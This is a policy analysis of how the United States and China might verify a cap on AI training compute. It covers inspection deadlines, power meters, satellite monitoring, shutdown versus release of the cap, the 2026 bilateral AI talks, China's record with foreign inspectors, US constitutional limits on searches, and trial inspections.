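
### Deadlines for access

In 2022, the United States spent months trying to arrange inspections and a commission meeting before it declared a violation. A fixed deadline would have shortened that period. A data center agreement could treat a delay of more than, say, two days in admitting a team as a refusal, whatever the explanation. It could also treat the postponement of a commission meeting as a refusal after a week.

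How long the whole process can take depends on the cap. The illustrative cluster reaches 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, which would leave time for two days to get access, 14 for the commission and 30 to agree on a response. Three such clusters training one model together would need only 39 days, less than the 46 days the process would take. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a single cluster needs 28 hours, so a violator could finish before the delegations met in Geneva.

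The time should also be counted from the last reliable reading, because a secret run may have begun before inspectors asked to enter. A power meter that reports daily would leave a gap of about a day, compared with almost two years between visits under New START's quota.

### Monitoring that continues during a dispute

After Russia suspended New START, the United States could still use its satellites because they needed no Russian permission. Sealed meters and cameras at data centers would also keep sending readings without visits, unless the inspected government cut them off. The other side would then know within a day and could start the dispute process at once.

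Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first and develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips later. If inspectors are normally present every day, their exclusion is obvious immediately.

The agreement should also forbid states from withholding monitoring data in retaliation. The American countermeasures of 2023 gave Russia some reason to return to the data exchange, but Russia did not return. They also left Russia with less information about American forces, which can only have made mistakes more likely. The agreement could instead allow a state with a grievance to retaliate through trade or chip exports.

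### Shutdown or release

DiNanno quoted the American strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that a detected violation matters only through its political and military consequences. An AI agreement could specify some consequences in advance.

A treaty could require an automatic shutdown if a site refused inspectors or its meter stopped reporting. The operator would have to switch off its chips until monitoring resumed, which would keep a violator from finishing a training run during the dispute. But the government that had refused inspectors would also have to carry out the shutdown, and nobody from the other side would be there to verify it. Satellite images might show that the cooling plant of a 200-megawatt site had stopped, but they would be much less useful for a small site.

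If AI chips needed a new code from both governments every week, either government could shut down the other's data centers by withholding its code, without the other's cooperation. Neither is likely to accept that. Accidental shutdowns would also be expensive. Two separate meters at each site would make them less likely, because a shutdown could then require both meters to fail.

The other possibility is mutual release, in which a refusal by one side frees the other from the cap. Lavrov's promise to observe New START's limits only while the United States did so is an example. The prospect of an arms race lasting years may be a reasonable deterrent for missiles, but with AI mutual release would deter the two sides less evenly. If the United States had five times China's computing capacity, it could match a 58-day Chinese run in about 12 days, while China would need about 60 days to match a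 12-day American run.

Releasing the other side from the cap also suits a government that wants to escape the cap itself. It could refuse an inspection, wait for the other side to start training and then claim that it had to compete. A limited release would reduce this temptation. For example, the other side might be allowed one training run no larger than the violator's suspected run, under the agreement's normal monitoring. Even a limited release would not improve safety if the cap existed because large models were dangerous no matter who trained them.

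An automatic shutdown seems the better first step, if it is short and applies only to the disputed site. Full release should come last. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a dangerous project. Such pressure might work on a small country, but it is hard to imagine either great power accepting it from the other.

### Notice before withdrawal

The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and New START required three. Notice is meant to give the other side time to prepare, but the INF period offered little protection because both governments had suspended the treaty by the day the United States gave notice.

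An AI agreement would need to keep both the cap and the inspections in force until the withdrawal notice period ended. That period should be longer than the longest training run that could plausibly have escaped detection. With 90 days, inspectors would have time to examine records of any 12-day or 58-day run that had started shortly before the notice. Both sides could then prepare for the end of the cap and start training on the same day.

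If one state barred inspectors, a long notice period would be unfair to the other, which would have to obey the cap while its rival trained models in secret. The parties could therefore keep the 90-day notice period for ordinary withdrawal and allow a much faster exit after a confirmed refusal.

### Inspection without inspectors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes replacing New START's on-site inspections with satellite monitoring, because Russia opposes intrusive inspections. The United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits and resume its data exchanges and notifications. They would paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers so that satellites could identify them. They would also uncover the front of a missile as a satellite passed so that its warheads could be counted.

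The idea has a precedent in SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons that relied largely on satellites. Its proponents accept that a satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so a count gives only the maximum number of real warheads. They argue that this would still expose a large buildup and would be easier to negotiate than inspections.

A data-center version would have to rely on power and cooling equipment, and it would suit some rules much better than others. The table uses the illustrative chips, which draw two kilowatts each, and a threshold of roughly 10 megawatts, above which satellites can reliably detect a data center.

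| Rule | What satellites could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| All large clusters switched off | Idle cooling plants and disconnected power supplies | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| No site faster than 10^20 FLOP per second | Whether a site has much more cooling than the 80 megawatts allowed | Newer chips that do more work per watt |
| No site faster than 10^19 FLOP per second | Little, because a site at the limit uses only 8 megawatts | Most violations |
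| A cap on each training run | Whether a large site is operating | What it is computing |

Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about as much power as a few household ovens, so satellites could not help enforce that rule.

Displays would work best for a complete halt. An operator could disconnect a site's main transformers and leave them in an open yard, where satellites could see them. A 200-megawatt site could not resume training until workers had moved the transformers back or brought in many generators. Either job would probably take days and be visible from space, so the other government would have some warning before training resumed.

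## Whether Washington and Beijing would admit each other's inspectors

The United States and China began a new series of talks on AI in September 2026. They have since discussed incidents, testing before release and military use, but neither government has mentioned data center inspections or a limit on training in its public account of the talks.

### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying such talks were possible "because we are in the lead".

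Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It was the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

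The channel resembles the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which later carried treaty notifications. It could also carry notifications under an AI treaty, but for now each government decides what to report.

Describing the agenda in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

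Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said in its account that the countries should keep AI under human control, but named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

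United Daily News reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Neither government offers to slow down

Trump has fairly consistently opposed limits on AI. On 24 September, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him telling other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", while VOA has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters a little because an opponent of "globalist" rules would object to foreign inspectors.

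Trump sounded more flexible after the summit. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead.

Xi has spoken more favorably about safeguards than Trump has. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged them at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Xi again called for preventing AI security risks, according to a Xinhua account quoted by Rediff (2026). But a government can support human control of AI without accepting any limit on training, and these accounts contain no Chinese offer to slow down.

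Beijing has long argued that its nuclear arsenal is too far behind the American and Russian ones to belong in arms talks, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026). It could raise the same objection about AI, since the United States has perhaps five to seven times its computing capacity.

The argument would be weaker against a cap on individual training runs. An equal cap would stop the leader first and give the other side time to catch up. China therefore has some reason to want a cap, and the United States has a reason to refuse one as long as it believes it can stay ahead.

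### Limits, deterrence or national rules

Many researchers who study verification want a negotiated limit, and the draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest example. A few politicians want to go at least as far. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than inspection. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to giving that rival dominance. This would require good spies but no inspectors. It would also make it more dangerous for a state to declare its data centers, because the other side would be openly planning to attack them.

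Other analysts favor more modest cooperation. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) focuses on the incident line. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Release rules would be much easier to agree on than inspections, because each government could enforce them on its own companies without admitting the other's officials. But a government that wanted to cheat could exempt its own secret project. National rules would be more useful as preparation for inspections, if they required companies to keep the chip inventories and training logs that foreign inspectors might one day check.

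### China's record with foreign inspectors

China has accepted several kinds of foreign inspection, though none at its nuclear weapons sites.

| Arrangement | What China accepted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards agreement, in force since 1989 | IAEA inspections of civilian nuclear sites | The IAEA chooses only from sites that China offers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | International inspectors at chemical plants and former weapons plants | In practice, inspectors visit declared sites |
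| Border-force agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, signed in 1997 | Exchanges of troop data, and visits by the other side's inspectors | Covers a zone within 100 kilometers of the border and excludes strategic missile forces |
| Visits to buyers of controlled American goods, under a 2004 understanding | American officials at Chinese companies | China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and takes part |
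| Audit inspections, since 2022 | American inspectors with access to complete audit files | Covers accounting firms, not their clients' premises |

The border agreement is the closest of these to INF, because neighboring states inspect each other's forces with equal rights. It limits China to 130,400 troops in the zone and the other four countries to the same total combined. In return, China got a quieter border with its former Soviet rival. The agreement shows that Beijing doesn't reject reciprocal military inspection in principle, but inspecting conventional troops near a border reveals much less than inspecting a data center would.

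The other two useful cases involve American pressure. During the pandemic, China's commerce ministry delayed many US checks on companies that had bought controlled goods. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced that it would put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, the company could face much harsher export restrictions. The checks resumed, and that December Washington took about 25 Chinese companies off the list.

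The dispute over audits had lasted more than a decade. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but Beijing had refused the board full access on grounds of sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years running, which put more than 150 companies at risk.

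In August 2022, Beijing signed an agreement allowing the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The board could choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. More than 30 of its people then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, which suggests that the access was real. Inspectors could view especially sensitive information but not copy it, and a similar rule could work for a data center's logs.

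In both cases, Washington controlled something Chinese companies wanted. Access to American AI chips could serve the same purpose, but it may be losing value. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent sees few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under license, as Chinese companies try to build their own.

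Access to rented chips may be a better bargaining tool. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. Business Standard lists Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil among the countries affected. Washington could offer to relax the limits for data centers that accept inspection. Beijing would probably still want to send its own inspectors to the United States, which neither the audits nor the export checks allowed it to do.

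Inspectors would also need legal protection. At the end of November, the US government warned that new Chinese regulations could put companies at risk for checking their supply chains and could stop some managers and employees from leaving China. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of distorting the facts. Whoever is right, a private auditor would take a risk that INF inspectors did not, because the treaty gave them immunity from arrest.

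### Private property and the Fourth Amendment

The United States has a longer record than China of admitting foreign inspectors, including hundreds of Soviet and Russian teams. But its data centers belong mainly to companies that could afford to fight an inspection in court.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and a treaty does not remove that protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that federal safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in.

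Congress dealt with this problem in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The government first asks the owner of a chemical plant for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They do not need evidence of a crime, but they must show that the treaty covers the plant and that they selected it on reasonable grounds. A random draw from a list of declared data centers would probably meet this standard.

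An inspection of an undeclared site would be much harder. Under the 1998 law, if the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Suppose a spy told China about a hidden cluster in Nevada. China almost certainly wouldn't identify the spy to an American judge, who might then have too little evidence to issue a warrant. The United States could therefore fail to provide access even if its government wanted to comply.

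The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches when it grants access during a challenge inspection, as long as it doesn't use them to hide a violation. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, and Beijing would have good reason to dislike it. Chinese courts are unlikely to stop an inspection that their government has approved, so the exception would mostly protect American sites.

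If a legal challenge delayed an inspection by a week, the illustrative cluster could perform 6×10^25 FLOP in that time, six times a cap of 10^25. The agreement would therefore have to require meters to keep running and forbid the deletion of logs while a judge considered the case.

Congress could avoid many of these disputes by requiring operators of large clusters to consent to inspections in advance as a condition of their license. A court might accept that more readily than warrantless searches. The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. A cloud company's consent might not cover its customers' data, which is another reason to focus inspections on chips and power.

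### Two industries, two reactions

The American chemical industry supported inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its trade association advised negotiators, took part in trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. Companies had helped design the rules that protected their secrets. They also stood to lose exports if the United States didn't join, because the convention restricts trade with non-members.

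Drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors under a proposed system for the Biological Weapons Convention could steal the methods or microbes behind a valuable product. The US government rejected the proposal in July 2001, saying that it would put national security and business secrets at risk without doing much to catch cheaters.

AI companies are more like the drug companies, since a few files can contain most of a model's value. Still, the chemical industry's experience suggests that AI companies would cooperate more if they helped write the rules early and lost business by staying out. A government could, for example, let only inspected data centers serve foreign customers.

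### Would outside evaluators prepare the way?

American AI companies have begun to promise outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Later that month, six American technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press describes it as a form of self-policing.

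These promises could help because a company that admits evaluators has to decide which rooms and records they may see, train its staff and keep its paperwork in order. It might also find that outsiders can work there without leaking its secrets.

But the promises are weak evidence about whether a company would admit Chinese officials. Evaluators mostly study what a model can do and how the company manages its risks, while treaty inspectors would count chips and look for unreported training. A company can also choose an evaluator it trusts and end the arrangement if it goes badly. It might even argue against foreign inspection by claiming that independent evaluators are already checking. Beijing has no reason to accept that claim unless it can help choose the evaluators or test their instruments.

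### Why Moscow changed its mind

Soviet governments had long treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying. Their position changed in less than two years:

- In January 1986, Gorbachev offered on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons.
- In July 1986, American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group, set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site.
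- In September 1986, the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Stockholm Document. Each had to accept up to three inspections a year of military activities and could not refuse them.
- In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to American missile defense.
- In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet military exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm rules.
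- In December 1987, Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

Several things had changed. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race on a weak economy. The treaty would also remove the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. Soviet leaders feared these missiles because they could strike with only minutes of warning. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had shown how much damage secrecy could do. The leadership also no longer trusted the military's reasons for keeping inspectors out.

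Some of this has a parallel today. Xi probably has the authority to overrule Chinese officials who oppose inspections. Trump has wanted to negotiate arms control since the 1980s, according to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START (Averre 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). A serious AI accident might also change minds as Chernobyl did, but a government could just as easily respond with more secrecy.

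The United States and China lack the most important condition for mutual inspection, as they have no deal in view that both want. Both still hope to gain from building more capable AI, and it is hard to see why either would accept the embarrassment and risk of inspections just to verify a limit it does not want. By 1986, Washington and Moscow had been negotiating over intermediate-range missiles for years, and each wanted the other's gone. Inspection removed an obstacle to a deal they already had reasons to make.

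American willingness is uncertain too. Washington scaled back its demands for INF inspections once Moscow began to agree to them. If Beijing offered to open its data centers in exchange for access to American ones, Washington might again find reasons to object.

### Trial visits and joint tests

The governments could try out inspection methods before agreeing on a limit. Nuclear weapons may provide the first test of whether they would admit each other's inspectors. In October 2026, reports emerged that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visits to each other's national laboratories and nuclear test sites. China denied it, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*.

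Trump's position is unclear. Fakti.bg says he answered yes when asked on Fox News whether he would propose inspections in all three countries. Kommersant, covering the same interview, says he gave no precise answer about whether he would insist on them.

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories held exchanges on arms control and on protecting nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated monitoring equipment together in Beijing. The program ended soon afterwards, amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. A similar program on AI would be just as vulnerable to a spy scandal.

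The best precedent for a joint test of instruments dates from 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. The governments then negotiated new measurement rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

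An AI version could use a small cluster that contained nothing secret. With 128 H100s at 40% utilization, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 54 hours. The host would record the actual amount of computation, and the visitors would use a power meter and a sample of the logs to submit an estimate before seeing the host's figure. Repeating the test with different programs would show whether the visitors could come close to the 1.3% accuracy needed to enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP at the 100,000-chip cluster.

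A trial visit could test chip counting in the same way. Suppose the host puts false serial numbers in five of 100 racks and the visitors open 20 at random. They should find at least one of the five in 68% of trials. If they did much worse, either their equipment or their access would need to improve.

The two sides could hold the first trials in a third country, at a university or an older commercial site, and move to each other's territory later. The dialogue would be a natural place to arrange the trials, since Bessent already expects it to cover methods for testing models. Neither government would have to accept a cap or show the other a valuable model, so a refusal even to try would be discouraging.
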